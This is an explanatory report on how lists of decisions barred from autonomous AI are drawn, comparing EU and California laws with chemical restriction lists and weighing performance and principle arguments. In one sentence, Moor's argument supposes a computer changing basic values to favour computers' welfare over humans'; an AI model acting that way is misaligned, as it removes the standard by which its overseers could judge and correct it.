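# Decisions barred from autonomous AI: how the lists are drawn and revised

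## What a list of barred decisions is, and how chemical restriction lists work

Some laws and company policies name decisions that an AI system may not make on its own, such as dismissing a worker or refusing medical cover. Software may help prepare such a *barred decision*, but a human has to make it. A published set of barred decisions is a kind of *restriction list*, which names things that people may not make, sell, use or do, or may do only under stated conditions. Most such lists for AI are recent, but chemical regulators have run theirs for decades. They have had to settle what belongs on a list, how to word an *entry* (one item, with its scope, conditions and dates), whom to exempt and when to change the text.

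The EU's directive on platform work, which covers couriers, drivers and others who get their jobs through an app, contains a clear example of a barred decision. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being", as must any other decision that would do the worker equivalent harm. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to bring their national laws into line.

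Suppose a delivery platform's software detects that one courier's parcels often go missing. The software can have one of three roles. It can advise a manager, who receives a fraud score with the delivery records and decides what to do. It can decide subject to *human review*, marking the account for closure, which takes effect only after a person with the power to change the decision has checked the case. Or it can decide alone, closing the account without anyone at the company checking the case.

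The directive clearly permits a system to advise and forbids it to decide alone. It regulates systems that "take or support" decisions, and entitles the worker to an explanation in both cases. It is less clear about human review. A person who clicks "confirm" on two hundred closures in a morning has in some sense taken two hundred decisions, but Article 10(5) by itself does not settle whether that is enough.

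California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027, is more explicit about software that helps with human decisions, covering it along with software that replaces them. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) page, an employer may not rely "solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer that relies on it "primarily" must have a human corroborate the result, using the system's own data or other material such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the human cannot corroborate the result, the employer may not use it. The California State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) described the bill as the first such law in the United States. The ban's scope depends heavily on the word "solely", which has its own legal history.

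### Autonomy as a design choice

The three roles are fairly easy to tell apart when a system produces one score about one person, but harder when the system is an *AI agent*, which plans and carries out a series of actions through software tools with little step-by-step instruction. An agent that handles a platform's fraud cases might take forty steps in an hour, only one of which closes an account.

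In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as how far its developer designed it to operate without its user. The developer chooses the level of autonomy separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, while an agent that can only operate a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. To illustrate this, they keep the model, tools and environment fixed, give the agent one request (to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022), and vary only the user's role.

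| Level | User's role | How the research request proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks; the user can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work and asks for the user's views; the user can pause it and request changes, but cannot take over |
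| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is blocked or needs sign-off, for instance at a login screen or before it compiles the final report |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch |

If Feng and colleagues are right, a company can obey a ban on AI deciding alone without weakening its model, though it has to make the system stop and wait for a person. This seems correct, and it removes the objection that barring decisions holds back the technology itself. The bans do slow decisions down and take up staff time.

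The levels do not correspond exactly to barred decisions, though. The "user" in this scheme can be another AI system, so a level 4 agent could get its approvals from a second agent without any human involvement. A level also describes how an agent works in general, while a list names specific decisions. A level 4 agent could settle customer refunds unaided and still comply with the platform directive, as long as it leaves account closures to a human. A level 5 agent with the power to close accounts could not comply, because its design gives no one a way to intervene first.

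Feng and colleagues point out that a developer can instruct an agent to seek approval before consequential actions, but the agent may not reliably determine which actions are consequential. A list of barred decisions partly addresses this problem because its drafters make some of those judgments in advance. Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", in which an outside body tests an agent and sets the highest level of autonomy at which it may run with given tools in a given environment. A change in tools or environment would require renewing the certificate. Unlike a certificate, which limits a particular agent, a list restricts particular decisions regardless of which system makes them.

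### Banning a use and banning sole decision

People easily confuse barred decisions with banned uses of AI, which are forbidden even when a human is involved. Most of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act consists of bans on uses. The article forbids companies to sell, deploy or use AI systems for certain manipulative, exploitative and surveillance practices, and its bans have been in place since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

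The newest additions show how little the human role matters there. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The legislators' reasoning, in the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider may not market a system intended for such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates it for lack of reasonable safeguards. A deployer may not use any system for the purpose of making it. Neither condition depends on who decides, so the ban would apply even if a person directed every step of the editing by hand.

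Point (d) of Article 5, on predicting crime, is the reason for saying "most" of the article rather than all of it. It covers assessments of a person's risk of offending "based solely on" profiling or personality traits, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that crime prediction as such therefore remains legal. "Solely" here refers to what the assessment is based on, whereas in the California statute it refers to whether the employer relied on anything besides the machine.

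The two sorts of ban are easy to confuse because one law often contains both. The platform directive requires a human to make the decision to close an account. A few articles earlier, it forbids platforms from using automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, even to support a human's decision. SB 947 likewise forbids employers from using a system to infer an employee's protected status, even if a human checks the inference. A company that breaches a ban on letting a system decide alone can fix the breach by adding a competent human, but a company that breaches a ban on a use has to stop that use.

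This report counts a decision as barred only if a rule bans AI from making it alone. Article 5 is still useful evidence of how an AI list works once it exists. The Act requires the EU to keep the Article 5 list under review, and legislators have already added to it. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* considers whether that list and the Act's list of high-risk systems need changing. The platform directive's ban and California's are too new to have a record of review or revision.

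### How a substance reaches the EU's restriction list

Chemical restriction lists have a longer record. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, in force since 2007, has two lists that work quite differently. Annex XVII contains restrictions, which limit or ban the manufacture, sale or use of a substance.

Suppose Danish researchers find signs that a softening agent in yoga mats harms fertility. Denmark may propose a restriction if it finds a risk that is not adequately controlled and calls for action across the EU. The European Commission can also ask the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) to make the proposal. Either way, the proposer must prepare a dossier with the evidence, the suggested restriction and the case for it.

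ECHA publishes the dossier and opens a six-month consultation. Anyone may comment, including a mat manufacturer outside the EU, but ECHA warns that its committees may be unable to assess claims without supporting evidence. Two committees then give opinions by deadlines set in the REACH chapter *Restrictions process* (2007). The Committee for Risk Assessment has nine months from publication to say whether the proposed restriction is an appropriate way to reduce the risk. The Committee for Socio-economic Analysis has twelve months to assess the restriction's costs and its benefits to society. It also opens its draft opinion to two more months of comment, when the mat makers can comment again on price and substitutes.

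Both committees only advise. The Commission drafts an amendment to Annex XVII, a standing committee of member state representatives votes on it, and the European Parliament and the Council can scrutinise it before the Commission adopts it. The softening agent then has a numbered entry, which might ban the sale of mats containing more than a set percentage of it after a set date.

The Commission has closed several procedures without adding anything to the list, including one on cadmium in artists' paint in 2015 and one on substances in single-use nappies in March 2026. It ended a procedure on four phthalates (plastic softeners) in 2014, then restricted the same four after ECHA and Denmark brought a new proposal in 2016. The Commission also publishes a rolling list of restrictions in preparation, but being on it does not guarantee that a restriction will follow, according to SCI's *Europe unveils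 revised rolling list for REACH restrictions roadmap*.

The Commission may also skip the dossier and both committee opinions for substances in consumer products that the EU has already classified as causing cancer, mutations or reproductive harm. It did this for 33 substances in clothing, textiles and footwear. It could do the same for the yoga-mat softener if the EU had already classified the softener as toxic for reproduction.

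### The authorisation list

Annex XIV, the authorisation list, makes prohibition the default. After a fixed "sunset date", firms may use a listed substance only if they have obtained permission or the law exempts that use.

DGUV, the German statutory accident insurers' association, describes two steps by which a substance reaches the Authorisation List. ECHA first puts it on a candidate list of "substances of very high concern". To qualify, a substance must cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or persist and build up in living things, or raise equal concern for another reason, such as disrupting hormones. ECHA then chooses which candidates to prioritise. According to its *Recommendation for inclusion in the Authorisation List*, it considers a substance's properties, how widely its use disperses it and the volumes involved, and it consults for three months. Its recommendation gives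 the sunset date and an earlier date by which firms must apply if they want to continue using the substance.

The burden then falls on the firm, which can take 12 to 24 months to compile an application, according to *Authorisation for the use of substances of concern*, a Luxembourg government guide on Guichet.lu. The same two committees give opinions on the application, and the Commission decides. According to ECHA's procedure, the aim is to control the risks properly while suitable alternatives gradually replace the substance, where these are economically and technically feasible.

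2,4-dinitrotoluene (2,4-DNT), a carcinogen used in explosives, ammunition and car airbags, has been through both lists. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/859* (2026) recounts its history. When the sunset date passed in August 2015, no firm had applied for permission to use it, which implied that nobody in the EU was doing so. But authorisation does not cover imported articles, so products containing 2,4-DNT could still enter the EU. ECHA therefore proposed a restriction in 2021. Three bodies then influenced its wording in turn, each publicly giving its reasons. The risk committee agreed to the restriction in June 2022 but found the definition of "explosives" too loose. The socio-economic committee agreed that September and asked for three years' grace, instead of one, for seat-belt tensioners and car spare parts. The Commission accepted both changes, widened an exemption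 for military ammunition to cover all military articles, and adopted the restriction in April 2026 as entry 83.

The bans in the platform directive and SB 947 look more like entries in Annex XVII, since neither law has anything like the authorisation list. A platform cannot apply to a regulator for permission to let software close accounts by itself, however good its evidence.

### What is being compared

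The comparison is between procedures: who may propose an entry, what evidence they need, who checks it, who decides, and how the entry can be changed afterwards. It does not depend on how dangerous chemicals and AI are, so a reader who considers automated dismissal a minor nuisance can still ask whether the procedure for barring it is sensible. Few writers have attempted the comparison. *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation*, a post by the blogger ldodds, drew parallels between REACH and possible rules for AI, but concentrated on registering and testing systems and sharing data, and mentioned outright bans only in passing.

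Lists of barred decisions and chemical restriction lists differ most in how easily compliance can be checked. A laboratory can test a product against entry 83, which limits 2,4-DNT to 0.1% by weight. But a notice closing a courier's account reads the same whether or not a manager considered the decision. California's legislators responded by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once a claimant shows that the employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision. The employer must then show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on human corroboration and notice.

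## Reasons for keeping a decision from machines

A regulator might bar software from closing couriers' accounts on its own for either of two reasons. A *performance reason* is that the software does the job badly. It could mistake a broken scanner for theft, or close accounts so quickly that an honest courier loses a month's income before anyone notices. A *principle reason* is that a person ought to decide whether someone keeps their livelihood, even if the software would get more of the cases right. Only the performance reason goes away when the software improves.

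Performance reasons cover how serious errors are as well as how often they occur. People will tolerate more mistakes from a system that handles refunds than from one that performs amputations, because a wrong refund is easy to reverse. A surgeon's mistake is as permanent as a robot's, so irreversibility counts against the machine only if it errs more often or in a way that leaves less time to step in. For example, one flawed program can repeat the same mistake across ten thousand accounts overnight, while a careless manager would need months and would hear complaints along the way.

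People often confuse the objection that a machine will decide wrongly with the objection that it should not decide at all. A courier who complains that a computer cannot understand her situation may mean either. One way to find out is to ask whether she would still object if the computer had a better record than her manager.

### Weizenbaum and Moor on competence

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued from principle in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He held that a computer's intelligence, however acquired, will always be alien to human concerns, including those that judges and psychiatrists deal with. Even when a computer gets such a case right, he argued, it does so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", so people should not give it the case. The book also makes a milder argument, that people should not give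 computers tasks that demand wisdom until someone learns how to make computers wise.

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from abroad may treat patients better than anyone who grew up in the local culture, and a computer may be good at choosing antibiotics even though it never gets an infection. Moor argued that how well a computer makes a given kind of decision is an empirical question, which he thought was still open for most kinds at the time.

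He also described how to investigate it. A long enough record is sufficient when decisions are plainly right or wrong, as in betting on horses. When the standards are vague, as in grading students, the tester has to examine the reasons for each decision. One of his examples was MYCIN, a 1970s program that used more than 200 rules to recommend antibiotics and could explain its recommendations. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. The courier's case involves both kinds of standard. There is a right answer to whether she took the parcels, though the platform may never learn it. Whether she should lose her account over one missing parcel in a thousand is a matter of judgement, so a tester would have to examine the software's reasons.

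Moor wanted this scrutiny partly because people blame machines for their own decisions. He imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer had only identified the 20% of staff with the least seniority.

Moor's reply works well against someone who thinks computers are bound to decide badly, but it does not fully answer Weizenbaum, who had allowed that they might decide correctly. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, later makes a similar argument and explicitly allows that computers might decide correctly. It argues that people know torture is wrong partly because they have felt pain. A computer that has felt nothing might store moral facts but could not grasp their weight, and this would be a problem even if its decisions were no worse than a person's.

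It is less clear why the person affected should care whether the decision-maker feels the weight of the decision. An official who refuses forty benefit claims in a morning may not feel the weight of any of them, and nobody thinks the refusals are void for that reason. The argument also does not apply to a machine that is conscious and feels pleasure and pain, so even this principle is conditional.

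### Which decisions involve values

Moor considered three general rules for keeping decisions human and rejected them all. The first would reserve any decision that humans want to make, but he thought that if a computer's diagnoses would save many more lives, the computer should diagnose even when humans want to. The second would reserve any decision that humans make better, but it may be right to accept somewhat worse decisions from a machine to spare people dangerous or very tedious work. The third would forbid computers to make any decision that humans cannot override. Moor imagined computer-driven cars that crash far less often than human drivers do, except when their passengers take over, and concluded that people should not be able to override the computer in such a case. This conclusion poses a problem for today's lists, because human review consists largely of a power to override.

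Moor reserved for humans the choice of basic goals and values, and of the priorities among them. People judge every other decision by these, so if a computer changed them, say to favor the welfare of computers over that of humans, people would have no further standard for calling the change a mistake. Moor thought people would lose little by this prohibition, since humans rarely change their basic values anyway.

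Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objected that nobody can keep values out of a computer's decisions, because the two are intertwined. The courier's platform, for example, uses software that closes an account when the fraud score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more thieves but also dismisses more honest couriers, so whoever sets it decides how many honest couriers it is acceptable to dismiss to catch one thief. If the software learns the threshold from past cases, perhaps nobody has made that decision.

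This makes Moor's rule hard to apply. A narrow reading would bar almost nothing a legislator would think of listing, since no platform uses software to choose humanity's ultimate ends, while a broad reading would bar nearly every decision about a person.

The philosopher Scott Robbins takes a position in between, arguing that machines should not produce evaluative outputs. On this view, a machine may report that a bag contains a knife, which anyone can check by opening the bag, but it should not label the bag's owner "suspicious" or a job applicant "promising". Nobody can check such a label against a plain fact, so nobody can establish that the machine applies it well. If people let machines apply these labels, the machines' outputs also gradually determine what the labels mean.

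Moor would presumably answer that a tester can examine the reasons for a label, as experts did with MYCIN. A more practical problem is that a company can usually restate an evaluation as a prediction. It can replace "untrustworthy courier" with "80% likely to lose another parcel within a month" and still close the account. Robbins's distinction seems useful for spotting decisions that deserve attention, but a legislator who wrote it into an entry would encourage such relabelling.

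### Huq's case against a general right

*A Right to a Human Decision*, by the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), examines the broadest principled claim, that people have a right to a human decision whenever the state allocates a benefit or a burden to them. His main example was Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Because humans design and train every such system, Huq argued that the right is meaningful only if a human exercises judgement after the machine has classified the person. He tested four possible grounds for the right and found that none supports a general one.

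The first reason is accuracy. American courts judge accuracy by the whole process, which must keep errors acceptably rare across many cases. By that standard, people are entitled to whichever process makes fewer errors, and Huq thought the evidence often favoured machines for tasks that both people and machines can do. He cited research on domestic-violence defendants which found that replacing judges' decisions with machine-led ones could have cut the share of repeat offenders among those released from 20% to 10%. He also described how the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure in 2018 and dropped a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, replacing it with a human method that found far fewer.

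Another reason is that the person affected may want to take part in the decision and give her side. Huq doubted that the law protects participation for its own sake. Even in criminal trials, most defendants take part through a lawyer, and the law mainly protects their choice of lawyer. As for dignity, he argued that a hearing before a powerful stranger who quickly ranks you may be more humiliating than an impersonal form. The law professor Cary Coglianese quotes this passage in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He adds that eBay settles some disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and that customers who have used the system are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute.

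The third ground is that the state owes people reasoned and individual treatment. Huq pointed out that officials often act without giving reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case.

Huq had more sympathy for the fourth ground, the wider effects on society. Human decisions are slow and costly, which limits how often a state uses its powers. They also keep legal rules open to change, and they may check the power of organisations that hold the data. But he thought an individual right was a poor tool for these purposes, because scattered and vulnerable people would have to invoke it one at a time.

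Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the inference, on which much of this depends, that machines would improve decisions because humans decide badly. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations that this comparison leaves out. Huq's own introduction has a case that supports them, because a lower average error rate would have been no comfort to the person harmed. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result.

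Huq argued for better machines and proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning at least that the tool does not rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's usual standards of performance. He accepted limits on machines where data are scarce, where nobody can define the outcome to predict, or where the decision has an ethical component. But he called these technical constraints, and he was writing about the machine learning of 2020. Language models now write legal arguments, and Coglianese notes that one passed the uniform bar exam in 2023. Limits of this kind depend on how well machines perform, so they need rechecking as the technology changes.

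Huq's conclusion weakens the case for a general right to a human decision more than the case for a list of barred decisions. He allowed that wider effects could justify replacing a machine with a human in particular settings, depending on what other safeguards exist, and a short list requires a human only in particular settings. By his argument, though, a decision does not belong on the list simply because it matters to someone.

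### Who answers for a decision, and who makes it

The argument from accountability does not depend on how accurate computers are. If a decision gravely harms someone, somebody should have to explain it and, if it was wrong, take the blame. A computer cannot do this. As Moor put it, "One cannot sue a computer." If a computer decides alone, nobody answers for the harm, so a human should decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* likewise says that one use of the concept of responsibility is to help people assess which decisions computers should not make.

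People can still be responsible for a decision when a computer makes it. Employers answer for what their staff do and manufacturers for their products, often without having made the decision that caused the harm. Moor held that people who delegate a decision to a computer have a continuing responsibility to check its competence and to justify using it.

Lawmakers have also long delegated decisions to bodies they cannot fully follow. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) draws on American administrative law, under which Congress gives power to agencies that know more than it does. Courts often cannot judge whether an agency's decision was right, but they can check whether it gave its true reasons and considered all the evidence. Caputo suggests similar requirements for AI systems that take part in governance. He would still keep some matters, such as designing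 critical risk thresholds and rules for autonomous AI in the military, largely in human hands because of their significance for human life.

Having a person sign a decision does not guarantee accountability. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, in which a tool reads the hearing transcript and evidence and drafts a recommendation for a human referee to sign or revise. The plan aimed to cut the work on a ruling from three hours to five minutes. If the referee simply agrees with the draft, the claimant would get a signed decision with reasons that came from the tool.

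For most decisions, the need for accountability justifies requiring some person or company to answer for the outcome, but not requiring a human to decide. The argument for requiring a human to decide is stronger where the law punishes only people who intended the harm. A company can pay damages for a wrongful dismissal that nobody intended, but a court generally cannot convict anyone of murder or a war crime if nobody intended the harm.

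Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that she could one day be tried under the same law. A machine cannot be in that position, so they object purely on principle to machines passing judgment, however accurate the machines are.

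The argument that a decision should be made only by someone who could face the same decision also counts against many human judges. An immigration officer who is a citizen will never face deportation, and a platform's operations manager is unlikely to deliver parcels for a living. One could reply that they might have been in that position had their lives gone differently, but that makes the requirement rather weak. The argument fits juries and criminal courts best, and is much weaker when a company's employee makes a decision about a stranger's account.

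### What the public objects to

In the working paper *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to measure how much of the public's resistance to AI rests on performance and how much on principle. They surveyed 2,357 US adults, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each person rated a sample of occupations twice, first with AI as it was and then supposing that AI could do the job better than humans and for less money. They also built a scale for moral repugnance, the sense that using AI for something is wrong whatever the benefits. The paper's abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), gives totals of 940 occupations and 23,570 ratings, or ten occupations per person and about 25 people per occupation. The totals are therefore more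 reliable than the figure for any one job.

Respondents supported automating 30% of occupations with the AI available at the time, and 58% when they imagined AI that was better and cheaper. They still opposed automating 12% of occupations because they found it morally repugnant.

In the remaining 30% or so of occupations, people did not support automation but did not call it repugnant either. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a university newsletter's copy of a Harvard article, lists nuclear reactor operators, sports physicians and bakers among the jobs that people did not want automated even with better technology. Some respondents may have doubted that the AI would be as good as they were asked to assume. If so, the survey understates how often people object because of performance. Support for AI as an assistant was about 94% for current systems and 96%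 for improved ones.

On the seven-point repugnance scale, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and file clerks 2.17. Most of the high-scoring jobs involve caring for people or leading worship rather than making decisions about people. The clear exception is administrative law judges, adjudicators and hearing officers, grouped together at 5.62, whose work is similar to that of Nevada's referees. Friis and Riley place fraud examiners, who are also relevant to the courier, in a "moral friction zone", where AI is capable but people reject it.

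But the survey covered whole occupations, while a list bars individual decisions. A respondent might refuse an AI judge and still let software grant an uncontested extension of time. Respondents also did not have to say how they would feel about automating their own jobs. Friis and Riley also warn that the occupations the public protects tend to pay more and to employ disproportionately White and female workers, so a list based only on public feeling could reinforce racial and economic inequality.

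Another survey paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar split with a different method. Across four applications of AI, most participants were not opposed, but most of those who were said they would not change their minds even if AI proved beneficial. The paper suggests that moral intuition comes first and reasoning follows. If so, opponents who cite error rates may not be giving their real objection. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, have registered an experiment to test this more directly. They plan to ask roughly 1,500 US adults how much better an AI judge or an autonomous weapon would have to be before they accepted it. A respondent who would refuse however much it improved objects on principle.

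Public repugnance at letting a machine make a decision is some evidence for a principle against it, but cannot establish one alone. To assess the proposed right to a human decision, Shany (2023) examined how advocates and lawmakers have justified new human rights in the past and identified three elements: moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. Surveys provide evidence mainly about political support.

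### Launching nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is a single sentence, with no means of checking compliance. That December, the US Congress adopted a related policy, in its annual defence act, on how such a decision is carried out. Under this policy, the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

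Few people would dispute this entry, and both families of reasons support it. The performance reason is unusual because it is unlikely ever to lapse, even though better evidence would in theory remove it. Moor would have a tester look at a machine's record, but there is no record of nuclear exchanges to show that a machine handles them well, and nobody wants to create one. Simulations can help only as far as people trust their assumptions. Huq's condition that machines need enough historical data leads to the same result.

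Accountability is a weaker principled reason for keeping nuclear launch decisions from machines than it seems, because a large nuclear exchange might leave no court to hold anyone to account. Moor's rule about basic values fits better, because a decision to launch weighs the survival of one population against the deaths of another, which is clearly a choice of priorities.

Neither the leaders' sentence nor the principle in the statute specifies how much of the work leading up to a launch decision a machine may do. Moor wrote in 1979 that computers already made part of the decision about whether to launch missiles, and he worried that people would be deceived about how competent the computers were. A president who has minutes to respond to a computer's warning still makes the final decision, but the warning may have largely determined it.

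### Selecting human targets

Autonomous weapons can find and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The two families of reasons can lead to different conclusions about these weapons. The performance reason is that the weapon may mistake a civilian for a soldier, and nobody can undo the killing. But sensors and software may improve until a weapon makes fewer such mistakes than frightened young soldiers do. Someone who objected only to the mistakes should then accept the weapon, and perhaps insist on its use.

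Someone whose reason is one of principle would not. Accountability is a strong reason here, because war crimes generally require a person who intended to do wrong, and a commander who sends out a weapon without choosing its targets may not have intended any. The Oxford argument also seems stronger for killing than for refusing benefits, since it concerns a machine's inability to understand what a person loses by dying. Huq added that if human involvement slows the use of lethal drones without seriously harming a war effort, there may be an obligation to keep a human in the loop to stop such killing from multiplying. This reason is about consequences, but greater accuracy would not remove it, since armies might well use a more accurate weapon more often.

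Governments have not agreed to bar machines from killing without human control. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members, held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating rules to limit or prevent such killing (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Midway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, attributes the weak result to Russia's opposition.

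*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed over the last two days. Løvold writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but his account is specific. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol. On Friday afternoon this became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still provided for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but now left open whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

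The convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision, which no single government can do to an EU chemical restriction. The states with the most advanced weapons have the most to lose from a ban, and each of them had a veto in Geneva. Better arguments from either family would probably not have changed the result.

### How the reason shapes the entry

An entry that bars software because it performs poorly should have a review date and a test for removal. Without them, the ban will stay in force after the software has become better than the people making the decision, and those affected will go on suffering the extra errors. Huq's argument from accuracy applies fully to such a ban.

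The drafters need to fix several details of the test in advance. They should compare the courier's software with managers as they actually work, with two hundred cases in a morning, and not with an ideal manager who reads every file. They also need to settle which errors count. Huq notes that for bail tools the usual measures of wrongful flagging cannot all be equal between groups at once. A company that may choose its measure afterwards can therefore probably find one that it passes. Where the standard is vague, as with how much loss justifies dismissal, Moor's point applies: a success rate is not enough, and somebody has to read a sample of the software's reasons.

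Chemical law is a good model for entries based on risk. REACH restricts a substance because it poses a risk, and there would be no reason to keep restricting it if it turned out to be harmless. The chemical lists offer little guidance on entries based on principle, because no regulator bans a solvent for being wrong to use even if it hurt no one.

An entry that rests on principle should not be removed because a vendor's tests show better accuracy, but its basis can disappear in other ways. If the decision was barred because nobody would answer for it, a law that makes a named officer of the company answer for it may be enough. If it was barred because the public found the idea repugnant, opinion may shift, and Riley himself expects that it could. An entry based on the principle that people should be judged by their equals would probably last longest, since the only change in the machine that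 would affect it is becoming a member of the community.

Many entries will have both kinds of reason, and legislators should record each one separately. Error rates are easier to cite than principles, so a legislature that thinks a human should decide dismissals may be tempted to publish only the statistics on wrongful dismissals. If a company later has software that makes half as many mistakes as its managers, it would be entitled, on the stated reason, to have the entry removed.

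## Criteria for putting a decision on the list

People who agree that machines should not make some decisions alone may still disagree about which ones. The belief that automated decisions can ruin lives is a reason to list evictions, but it does not settle whether to list parking fines. Drafters therefore need *listing criteria*, the tests a candidate must meet to go on a list. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty to eliminate or restrict long-lasting toxic chemicals, has unusually explicit criteria, several of them numerical.

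### How the Stockholm Convention screens a chemical

Any member government may nominate a chemical. The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee, a group of 31 experts nominated by governments, then checks the chemical against the four screening criteria in Annex D of the *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention, 2020), all of which it must meet.

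| Property | Numerical threshold | Other evidence the committee may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life of more than two months in water, or more than six months in soil or sediment | Evidence that the chemical otherwise lasts long enough to justify concern |
| Bioaccumulation (build-up in living things) | Concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the water or, without such data, a log Kow above 5 | High build-up in other species, high toxicity, or monitoring data from living things |
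| Long-range transport | Half-life in air of more than two days, for a chemical that travels mainly by air | Measurements far from any source, or monitoring data that suggest travel by air, water or migratory animals |
| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm to health or the environment, or toxicity data that suggest possible damage |

If a chemical has a half-life of two months, half of it remains after two months and a sixteenth after eight. Log Kow measures how much more readily a chemical dissolves in octanol, an alcohol that stands in for body fat, than in water. A value of 5 means the chemical dissolves 100,000 times more readily in octanol.

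The thresholds are less strict than they look, because the committee can pass a chemical that misses one if other evidence is good enough. The treaty's negotiators set a threshold for how long a chemical must last but none for how much harm it must do, although harm is presumably what people care about most.

A chemical that passes the screen goes through two more stages before the committee makes a recommendation. Under Annex E, the committee writes a *risk profile* to decide whether the chemical, by spreading far from its sources, is likely to cause harm significant enough to warrant global action. If so, it prepares a *risk management evaluation* of possible controls and their social and economic effects under Annex F, then recommends whether to list the chemical. The member governments make the final decision at their Conference of the Parties. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's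 *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025), governments have listed all 22 chemicals the committee has recommended, though sometimes with more exemptions than it advised.

Costs enter only at the third stage, so a manufacturer cannot cite the jobs it provides to rebut evidence that its product builds up in fish. A body that listed barred decisions in the same way would first establish whether automated refusals of medical cover do serious harm, and only then ask what it would cost to have doctors make those decisions. This order seems sensible because, if one discussion covers both questions, the expense of a remedy can easily make the evidence of harm look weaker.

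### The deadlock over brominated dioxins

In 2024 the committee agreed that a group of brominated dioxins and furans met the screening criteria, but in 2025 it could not agree on whether they should pass the second stage. These chemicals are produced only as by-products of processes such as burning waste, recycling plastics and making flame retardants.

The group could in theory contain up to 4,200 variants, far more than anyone has data on. Andreas Buser, the Swiss member who drafted the risk profile, reported that variants with four to eight halogen atoms definitely persist long enough, those with two or three probably do, and those with a single bromine atom probably do not. Where toxicity data were missing, the draft used *read-across*, inferring a chemical's effects from those of a close relative, in this case the chlorinated dioxins, which have been on the treaty's lists since 2001.

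Members from China, India and the Maldives found the evidence unconvincing. Xuezhi Xiao, the Chinese member, said that studies on cancer in humans were lacking and that local sources of pollution had to be ruled out. Nosiku Munyinda, the Zambian member, replied that the objectors had no evidence to disprove the harm, and that a lack of scientific certainty should not delay the proposal. Xiao answered that the burden of proof lay with those who wanted the proposal to advance.

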